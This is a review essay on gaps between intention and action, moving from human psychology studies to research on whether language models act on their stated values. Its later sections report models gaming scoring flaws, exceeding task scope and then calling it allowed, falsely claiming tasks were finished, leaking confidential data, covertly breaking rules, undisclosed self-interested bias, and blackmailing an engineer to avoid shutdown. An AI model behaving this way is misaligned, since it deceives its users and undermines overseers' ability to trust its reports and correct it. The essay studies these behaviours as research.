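The correlation between intending and acting here is about 0.41, almost the same as the real average, yet half of the people who intended to act did nothing. In exercise research, too, only about half of those who intend to exercise do so.

The people who did not intend to act were far more predictable, since 90% of them didn't. Of the 340 people who acted, 300 had intended to. In this example, an intention is close to necessary for action but far from sufficient. Persuading people to form an intention therefore achieves something, though on these figures half of them can be expected not to act.

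The 40 who acted without intending to may include a man who had no plans to get vaccinated until a pharmacist offered him the injection while he was collecting a prescription. His case helps explain why making an act easier can lead more people to do it even when nobody has changed their mind.

Of the 300 who intended to act but didn't, some forgot, some changed their minds, some found the clinic closed, and some remembered but stayed home anyway. Only those in the last group could be examples of what Malthus described. Holton's distinction between abandoning a resolution for a good reason and abandoning it too readily would divide the 300 in a similar way.

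Intentions predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated. Intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or competes with other goals. They are also weaker predictors among poorer people, perhaps because the same goal takes a larger share of their time and money. That fits Jensen's results in the Dominican Republic, where poorer boys learned that schooling raised earnings more than they had thought but didn't stay in school longer.

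### If–then plans

Psychologists have tried to help people act on good intentions they already have. The best-known method is the *implementation intention*, or if–then plan, which Peter Gollwitzer developed in the 1990s. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast it with an ordinary intention, which specifies only the result a person wants.

Suppose a man intends to take a blood pressure tablet every day but often forgets. To make an if–then plan, he chooses a moment he will easily recognise, such as pouring his morning coffee, and decides exactly what he will do then. He joins the two in a sentence, "If I pour my morning coffee, then I will take my tablet," and repeats it to himself a few times. When he pours his coffee the next day, he is more likely to notice that it is time for his tablet, and he can take it without deciding again. "If I have time, then I will take my tablet" would help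 much less, because he would still have to decide whether he had time.

The method ties his intention to something he is bound to notice. This addresses one of the conditions in Godwin's theory, that a truth governs conduct only while it is present to the mind. The method doesn't give him new information about blood pressure or a stronger reason to care about it.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that implementation intentions had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on goal achievement. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary article *Implementation Intentions* gives a lower overall average of 0.36, and an average of 0.27 for behaviour.

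Publication bias may make even these averages too high. Statistical corrections for it rely on different assumptions about which experiments are missing. One method lowered the overall figure from 0.36 to 0.35, while another lowered it to 0.15. For an act that half of people perform anyway, an effect of 0.65 would raise the rate to about 77%, and one of 0.15 to about 57%. If–then plans probably help on average, but much less than the first estimates suggested.

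Two experiments that used official records had widely different results. The first, reported by Sheeran and Orbell in 2000, involved 114 women at a medical practice in rural England who were due for cervical screening. Some were asked to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Within three months, 92% of them had attended, compared with 69% of the others, so the plans cut non-attendance by about three-quarters. But nearly all the women were already keen to go, and only half of those who received a questionnaire returned it.

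The other experiment covered 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked a random group whether they intended to vote, then what time they would go, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% in this group and 42.9% among people who received no call. The estimated increase among people the callers reached was 4.1 percentage points, which implies that they reached about 22% of the group (0.9 divided by 4.1). Because the comparison group received no call, a simple reminder might have caused part of the increase.

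Sheeran and colleagues found that plans work better when people are strongly motivated, use the "if" and "then" wording, and rehearse the plan. Motivation may explain why the women in England responded so strongly. The method is more limited for people who don't much want the result, because they have little reason to follow the plan when the moment comes.

### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

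Most studies of persuasion measure one outcome, so comparing effects on belief and behaviour requires comparing different experiments. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) measured four outcomes in the same experiment. It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of 11 short exercises, collected from experts and designed to encourage action on climate change, or to a passage from a literary text.

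Participants rated their belief in the threat of climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat and emissions on social media. They could then do a tedious task, searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight pages. The project planted 333,333 trees in all.

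| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Effect compared with the literary text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer to home | 2.3 points higher |
| Policy support, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share | Reading gloomy news about the consequences | 12.1% higher |
| Pages of the tree-planting task | None | No increase |

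The three exercises that did best on the other outcomes all reduced tree planting. Gloomy news had by far the largest effect on willingness to share, which takes only a click, but people who read it did less of the work that planted trees. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a 2026 paper, tested three messages about what other people do or support. None of them increased belief, and one also reduced tree planting.

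The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which probably explains part of the reduction. The tree-planting task always came last, so participants may have had less patience left for it. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each exercise, five of the exercises seemed to increase tree planting. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because they had not planned the analysis in advance and people who spend longer on an exercise may differ from those who rush through it.

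There was also little room for improvement, since the average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and 53% of the comparison group completed all eight pages without any encouragement. Belief rose by only 2.3 points. If going from complete disbelief to complete belief led someone to finish four more pages, that rise would add only about 0.09 of a page (0.023 × 4), which the effect of a tiring exercise could easily hide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that belief in climate change has no influence on what people do for the climate.

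A correlation between attitudes and action can be misleading. In one study, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, and this held in every group. Yet writing a letter to a future generation increased policy support and reduced tree planting. In a related study, neither academics nor the public could predict how this and the other exercises would affect tree planting in the United States.

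### Three reasons why words and acts differ

When what people say doesn't match what they do, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The mismatch alone doesn't show that people were lying or that they are weak.

Some answers are insincere. People may claim to recycle because it sounds good, or hide a prejudice because it sounds bad. In the 1930s, a hotel owner may have thought his white customers expected him to refuse Chinese guests, and so told LaPiere that he did. When such a person acts differently from his answer, he isn't acting against his convictions, because the answer didn't express them. Researchers can look for insincerity by asking some people in private and others in public. If the answers differ, at least some of them depend on who is listening.

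Other answers are sincere but concern an imagined situation. *Experimental Social Psychology*, a textbook from the 1930s, points out that questions about attitudes usually refer to the future, and sometimes to a hypothetical one. An owner who honestly expected to refuse Chinese guests may have pictured strangers quite unlike the students who arrived. A better question would describe the guests, the time of day and the empty rooms, or be asked once the guests were standing at the desk.

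In other cases people sincerely intend to do something, get the chance, and still fail. LaPiere may also have met clerks who thought they ought to turn the couple away but couldn't bring themselves to do it, much as Huckleberry Finn thought he should turn Jim in but couldn't. Their failure would have benefited the couple. Plans, reminders and easier access can help people act on sincere intentions, but they don't address insincere answers about what people intend.

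In *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, a meta-analysis, attitudes had a correlation of 0.57 with people's intentions to save energy and 0.31 with the savings they reported. The second correlation may be lower because people exaggerate their intentions, misjudge what saving energy will be like, or sincerely intend to save energy but don't. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. For savings that researchers measured directly, the correlation was 0.34, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.67.

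To test Godwin's claim, researchers would have to check whether people still sincerely hold an intention when they fail to act on it. Comparing a January survey of intentions with gym visits in March can't show this, because people may have changed their minds in February. Researchers could instead contact people on the evening they had meant to go, and ask privately whether they still thought it best to go and whether anything was stopping them. Godwin would find it very hard to explain someone who answered that it would be best to go, that nothing was stopping him, and that he was staying at home.

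## Do language models act on the values they state?

Studies since 2025 have mostly found that language models' stated values predict their choices only modestly, although the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how researchers ask. Models are easier to study than people, whose thoughts at the time of a choice are hard to find out afterward. Researchers can ask a model about its values, give it a choice, and repeat both hundreds of times, starting a new conversation each time so that it has no record of its earlier answers.

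### What a model's self-description is worth

To measure stated values, researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people, or ask it which of two principles matters more. They then describe an imaginary situation in which values conflict and ask the model to pick an action. They usually call these picks revealed preferences, but the picks are closer to stated intentions than to conduct, because the model only names an action. Tests of language-model agents, which act in an environment such as a computer system, come closer to measuring conduct.

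A model's statement that it values honesty isn't by itself evidence that it believes anything. Developers train language models to continue human-written text, then to give answers that raters prefer. This could teach a model to write what a good assistant would write about honesty without making its choices more honest. A model's self-description is informative about that particular model only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than a general idea of AI assistants does.

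Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then described the situations and asked the models to predict their own rates. The predictions had almost no correlation with the measured rates (*r* = 0.04). When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The one consistent difference was that models given only descriptions predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

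In some tests, models describe their own behaviour better than chance. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick the description that best fitted their usual behaviour in everyday tasks. They picked their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But a model could beat chance just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave.

### General principles and particular cases

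In June 2025, Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten wordings. Their measure of deviation is

D = |share of scenarios in which the model follows the principle − share of general answers that favour it|

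If a model favours a principle in nine of ten general answers but follows it in only five of ten scenarios, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. D can't be negative, so random variation pushes it up. A model that answered at random would average about 0.18 with ten answers of each kind, despite having no principle to deviate from. Some of the choices counted as deviations also don't contradict the stated principle. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and chose to have a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five. Gu and colleagues counted it as a deviation when the model chose not to swerve into two people, but someone can accept one death to save five and still hesitate to accept two.

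Another example looks more like human self-deception. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to what they contribute. When a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses, it chose the explanation that he wanted more money. When the underperformer was "you", it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but neither contradicts the principle, since explaining why someone wants an equal bonus doesn't mean agreeing that he should get one.

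### Claimed and chosen altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how altruistically they chose. The models rated 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7, and their average rating was 5.65, or 77.5% of the way up the scale. Andric also gave them 17 dilemmas with one selfish and one generous option, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. They chose the generous option 65.6% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 48% to 85%. Andric concluded that models overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points.

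That conclusion depends on the two percentages measuring the same thing. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 doesn't predict that a model will choose generously 77.5% of the time, and harder dilemmas would have lowered the second figure without affecting the first. A generous person might well tell a friend not to give away his last $100. Andric also asked the models to advise a friend, because they hedged less that way, so they were choosing for someone else.

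The correlation between the two scores is more informative because it doesn't require them to share a scale. Models that claimed more altruism tended to choose it more often (*r* = 0.36). But with only 24 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.66.

### The same questions for models and people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people the same values questionnaire, along with multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. The questionnaire covers ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security and power. Each multiple-choice question offered four actions, written to express four different values. The correlation between how highly respondents rated the ten values and how often they chose actions expressing them was 0.32 for models and 0.41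 for people.

This is too little evidence to say that models are less consistent than people. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models adds little, because they all made nearly the same choices (correlations of 0.99 or more). Some of the human gap also came from inconsistent answers, since people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

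The models' agreement with one another suggests that the scenarios may measure values poorly. In one, a mother learns that her former partner will introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. She could demand a say in all future plans, propose a meeting to revisit what they had agreed, concentrate on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or appeal to family traditions. Proposing a meeting is probably good advice whatever her values. If many questions have an option like this, people and models will choose it whatever values they reported in the questionnaire.

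Huang and colleagues call their result a *knowledge–action gap*, but the term better fits a difference between what an agent can recognise and what it does when it must choose. They examined that difference in a second experiment. They named a value and asked four models which action best expressed it, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead told the models to answer as someone who strongly held that value, but the largest average drop for any model was only 3.9 points. Part of the drop may be reasonable, since someone who values achievement doesn't pursue it in every situation.

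### What happens when a model may stay neutral

Andric used two-option dilemmas because every model in his pilot study had chosen the "balanced" option every time. Gu and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Both results therefore depend on making models choose a side, though many give neutral answers when they can.

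In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They asked each model 1,200 questions about which of two values should take priority when they conflict, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings. They then ranked the values by how often the models chose each one.

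Next, the models chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. Earlier researchers had labelled each action with the values it supports. For example, reporting a lie might support truthfulness, while letting the lie stand to save a life might support protection. Each time a model chose an action, the values it supports scored a win and those supported by the other action scored a loss. Mahajan and colleagues turned these wins and losses into a second ranking using chess's Elo rating system.

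They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which for 16 untied values is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/680

where d is the number of places between a value's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Finally, they repeated the comparison with two extra answers, "equal" and "it depends", which they left out when they ranked the values.

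| General questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Meta's Llama, a correlation of 0.2 means that a typical value sits about six places apart in the two rankings, while 0.7 means less than four. The researchers changed only how they asked Llama about its values. The dilemmas and the rules for answering them stayed the same, so Llama hadn't become any more faithful to those values. When a model must choose between creativity and adaptability but has no settled preference, its pick is nearly arbitrary, and such picks scramble the ranking. In people, too, firmly held attitudes predict behaviour better than weak ones.

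The near-zero correlations in the last row don't show that the models' choices conflict with their stated values. Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, so their rankings were based on the few where they took a side. A model that answers "it depends" to both the general question and the dilemma is consistent, but its answers add nothing to the correlation. "It depends" is also a sensible answer when the question is whether privacy matters more than truthfulness.

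This is a strong objection to quoting any single figure as the size of the gap. The earlier results from forced choices may mostly show that models have few settled preferences between abstract values, rather than that they act against the preferences they have. But a gap remains, since even 0.7 leaves plenty of disagreement. The middle row also seems the most relevant to models in use, because an agent has to either delete a file or leave it alone, whereas a model can qualify a statement about its values.

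### Specific questions and separate conversations

Psychologists have found that people's attitudes toward a specific act predict that act better than their general attitudes do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 11 language models. Broad personality traits had correlations of no more than 0.07 with what the models did in three tasks. Attitudes and intentions about the task itself had an average correlation of 0.40 when the models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. This is slightly below the average of about 0.47 that the paper cites for people's intentions and behaviour, but the comparison is rough because the models' correlations describe variation within each model rather than differences between individuals.

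The link often depended on the questions and the task sharing a conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' answers | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the model could still see its questionnaire answers, so those answers could have shaped its behaviour instead of revealing a tendency it already had. This seems to explain the second row, where the models' self-reports stayed fairly stable between conversations but their behaviour did not. In the last row, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, whether the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation or separate ones. Overall,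 only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations.

Stated preferences can sometimes predict choices that a model has to follow through on. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for various tasks one at a time. In separate conversations, each model chose between two tasks and carried out its choice, and models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. But Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models did equally good work whether they were offered outcomes they had said they preferred, outcomes they disliked, or no reward. The models may already have been doing their best, or the promise of a reward may have meant nothing to them.

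### Models that disavow what they have just done

The clearest conflicts between what models say and what they do come from agents. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reports that several models sometimes exploited flaws in how a programming task was scored instead of doing the work. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit.

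The question came after the plan, so o3's "no" doesn't show that it had judged the plan wrong while making it. Godwin could say the same of his drunkard, who regrets the drink only afterwards. This explanation fits less well with what happened when METR added instructions beforehand. On one task, telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. The instruction was in o3's input, though it may not have influenced the plan. METR also suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are allowed.

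METR also had people attempt its tasks and paid them more for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Newer models disavow their cheating less dependably. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests of models including two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model sometimes tried to go beyond the scope of a task or break its rules. When the researchers asked about this afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding, in which case the model hasn't acted against its stated values.

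In a few cases, a model's written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. These cases are the closest models come to what Malthus described, but only if the reasoning concluded that the action was wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. It also describes company simulations in which models that do well on ordinary tests of judgement sometimes leaked confidential information when they had conflicting goals and the freedom to act. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

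### Which explanations carry over from people?

Language models' words and actions differ for some of the same reasons people's do, and for other reasons that depend on how developers build and train the models. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

| Explanation | Applies to people? | Tested in models? |
|---|---|---|
| The question was too general | Yes | Yes, by Kocielnik and colleagues |
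| The stated preference was weak | Yes | Yes, by Mahajan and colleagues |
| The answer was flattering | Yes | Partly, by Blandfort and Pawar |
| A new conversation removed the earlier statement | No | Yes, by Kocielnik and colleagues |
| Training rewarded agreeable statements more than consistent action | Perhaps | No, only proposed by Andric |

A flattering self-description can come from concealment or ignorance. Psychologists sometimes separate the two by asking people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to a specific one. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with language models and found no hidden self-knowledge. That suggests the models mostly lacked the information, though the researchers couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

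Models can also act on preferences they don't mention, as people do. In an example from *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models were asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. They gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and they didn't disclose the influence.

Andric's suggestion about training is plausible, because a rater can approve of a kind sentence at a glance but would have to compare a model's choices in many situations to see whether it acts kindly. A gap between statements and choices isn't specific evidence for this explanation, however, since people show a similar gap. Children also learn that saying the right thing earns praise, so models may differ from people only in degree.

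Malthus's explanation, that bodily desires overpower conviction, can't apply to language models, which have no bodies. METR suggests that training plays a comparable part in cheating, because developers reward models for high scores and exploiting a flaw is an effective way to get one. METR didn't test this, but other researchers have since found that rewarding models for solving reasoning problems makes them exploit such flaws substantially more often.

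## Does reasoning or explanation change what a language model does?

Letting a language model reason before it acts often changes what it does, but doesn't reliably make its actions match its conclusions or stated values. Training has done more, especially training on examples that explain why an action is right. The best evidence for this comes from one company's tests of its own models.

Researchers can also test models in ways that would be impossible with Godwin's drunkard. They can look for information inside a model as it makes a choice, and they can stop its reasoning halfway or insert a sentence to see whether its choice changes.

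### A grid, a key and a locked door

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters. The model has to find its way around walls, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. It writes out its reasoning, then moves left, right, up or down. The grid is simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best move from every position.

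Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model represented by training probes, small classifiers that read facts from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes predicted where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Their combined predictions gave a probability for each possible state of the game, and the researchers treat these probabilities as the model's belief. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

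The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the model's values from its choices. If the model usually steps up when it could have stepped right, this method assigns a higher value to the square above than to the one on the right.

### Ignorance and inconsistency

An action's *regret* is the value it gives up compared with the best action available. Okcu and colleagues split the expected regret into two parts:

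R = expected value of the best single action − expected value of the action taken

I = expected value if the state were known before choosing − expected value of the best single action

They call R the belief–action gap and I the value of perfect state information.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal being on the left and 0.2 to it being on the right. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has one of 0.2. If the model goes right, R is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Knowing where the goal was would guarantee a value of 1, so I is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the total regret is 0.8. If the model goes left instead, R is zero because it took the action its probabilities favored, but I is still 0.2 because the goal may be on the right.

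I measures how much worse an agent does because of ignorance. Socrates thought ignorance was the only thing that could be wrong with a man overcome by pleasure. R measures how far an action departs from the agent's own beliefs and values, which is closer to what Malthus described.

Okcu and colleagues calculated both for 3,194 decisions, first making the model choose immediately and then letting it reason. The table also shows how well the probes identified which square the model was on in states that were not in their training data.

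| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (R + I) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe found the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe was at most one square out | 95.5% | 60.8% |

R fell by about 43%, although the model's decoded belief about its location became less precise. Mistaken probes don't seem to explain the fall, since R also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right. On these figures, reasoning made the model's choices more consistent.

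The loss of precision may be due to where the probes read the activations rather than a loss of information about the grid, which was still in the model's input. After reasoning, the probes read the activations at the last three tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model may mostly be representing its next move.

A more serious problem is that the researchers inferred the values from the same kind of choices that R is used to evaluate. If those values had explained every choice, R would have been close to zero whatever the model was really pursuing, as long as the probes had located it correctly. The values predicted 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while random guessing would get 25%. So R may have fallen partly because the later choices were easier to explain. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, and halving all the values in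 a set would halve R without changing any moves.

Evidence for a gap also comes from a separate experiment with a four-room grid, which doesn't depend on R. When Okcu and colleagues used the same activations to fit values to the best moves instead of the model's own moves, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained information about good moves that the model's choices did not reflect, although good moves are also more regular and so easier to predict.

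In three decisions, the model chose a blocked direction and walked into a wall, although it correctly said that the direction was blocked when the researchers asked in a separate run. Because the runs were separate, the model may not have used that fact when it chose. Godwin could therefore still give his usual reply, that the agent did not have the truth in mind when it acted.

### When the choice settles

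Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose immediately. The probability of the move it finally made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to its final move in the text. Its preference had almost always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens.

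So much of the written reasoning comes after the choice it appears to produce. It may still be useful, because the model may be checking its answer. But someone who reads the reasoning to learn why the model acted could easily mistake a late justification for the cause.

Correcting a fact rarely explained a change in the model's preferred move. As the model reasoned, the researchers asked it six questions about its surroundings, covering the walls on each side, the key and the door. When its preferred move changed, at least one answer switched between right and wrong only 2.1% of the time. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, the model's judgment of the route may have changed, which the questions didn't cover.

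### Changing the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text affects the model's choice. They paired the grid from one decision with reasoning the model had written for another, in which it had chosen a different move. When the model had to choose immediately, it gave the move that had accompanied the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that grid.

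A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers added a remark that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the one the model had ranked second. The model always switched to the suggested move when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

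Editing the model's activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing the model's whole internal state over the last 12 or so tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

This comparison favours the text because the added sentence explicitly named a move, while the activation edits left the earlier reasoning in place for the model to use. The researchers also had no pattern already known to work on this model, so they couldn't tell whether their method was too weak or the information was stored in a form it couldn't change.

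The sentence experiment is still hard to reconcile with Godwin's view. The added sentence offered no evidence and didn't have to be true, yet the model usually followed it. The model might have noticed a mistake if the researchers had let it go on reasoning. The figures also come from one model in one small, predictable world, so they are weak evidence of how an agent that handles email or writes software would behave.

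### Working out the right answer and choosing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a plainer mismatch in a game with buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. To do well, the player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

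A standard rule for this game scores each button by its average payment plus a bonus that shrinks with each press. In one version the bonus is 1/√n after n presses. A button that has averaged 0.5 over four presses scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and one that paid 0.4 on its only press scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the player should press the second. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so the player tries each of them first.

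Schmied and colleagues told the largest version of Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it pressed the best button it had already tried, when it should have pressed an untried one first.

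The model had just written down the right answer, so ignorance can't explain these errors, but they don't show that a stronger competing preference caused them either. A person can read the wrong line of a shopping list without being weak-willed, and a medium-sized model from 2024 may have been bad at turning a long calculation into a move.

Written reasoning helped in the ordinary game. With ten buttons, the models tried about a quarter of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, the two larger models tried 65%.

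The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever leads to a high reward. The smallest model tried more of the buttons and came closer to the best possible play. Rewarding it for trying each new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say the training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones, so better play is only indirect evidence that the gap narrowed.

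With a simpler change, in which the researchers made the largest model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the standard rule. The model could use the information from those tries, and no longer had to explore unprompted to get it.

### Reasoning about values

Giving advice can involve moral values, unlike moving around a grid or pressing buttons. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning helps models act on their stated values when giving advice. They assembled 4,941 scenarios and asked models whether the advice in each should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, such as security and benevolence. The models then advised the user, either immediately or after writing four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values each reply expressed.

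The table shows how well the replies to 500 of the scenarios matched the stated values. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match between the models' principles and their actions in three models and raised it in Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues call it pseudo-deliberation when a model appears to reason from principles but doesn't act on them.

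Some of the omissions counted against the models may be sensible. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or excitement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. If a user asks whether to accept a promotion far from his sick mother, a good adviser may consider his ambition and then decide not to encourage it. Advice is also not quite conduct, since the user has to act on it.

The researchers then had other models compare a reply with the stated values and rewrite it. Up to two rewrites raised GPT-4o's score for immediate replies from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting its reasoning and letting it reply again raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444.

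The first improvement is partly built into the method, because the system accepted a rewrite only if the score didn't fall, and the final evaluation used the same kind of judge. Blind comparisons by people gave more independent support. Excluding ties, people preferred the rewritten replies to the immediate ones in 65–68% of cases. They preferred replies from corrected reasoning to the originals in 57–60%. Rewriting may well help the person who gets the advice, but it doesn't make the model more likely to act on its values next time.

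### Telling a model a principle, and training it on one

The easiest way to give a model a principle is to put it in the instructions. Models follow many ordinary instructions, but several of these experiments found exceptions. METR's instruction not to cheat had almost no effect on o3 on one task, and Gemma pressed the wrong button after the researchers told it to act on its own scores. When Okcu and colleagues told their model to disregard the reasoning they had transplanted, its choice changed in only 5.8% of cases.

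*Deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason from written rules. The developers first show a model the rules and collect examples in which it works out how they apply before answering. They then remove the rules from the input and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. Finally, they reward answers that a grader with access to the rules approves. The aim is for the model to recall the right rule without a reminder, which is close to what Godwin meant by making good reasons a "matter of habitual recollection".

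In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that this training reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In situations unlike the training examples, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

That test doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, since the model also learned from examples of good conduct. Anthropic has compared examples with and without reasons more directly. It started from its earlier study, *Agentic misalignment*, which put models in fictional situations that left them no ethical way to reach their goals. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one typical piece of reasoning, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but that its assigned goal mattered more.

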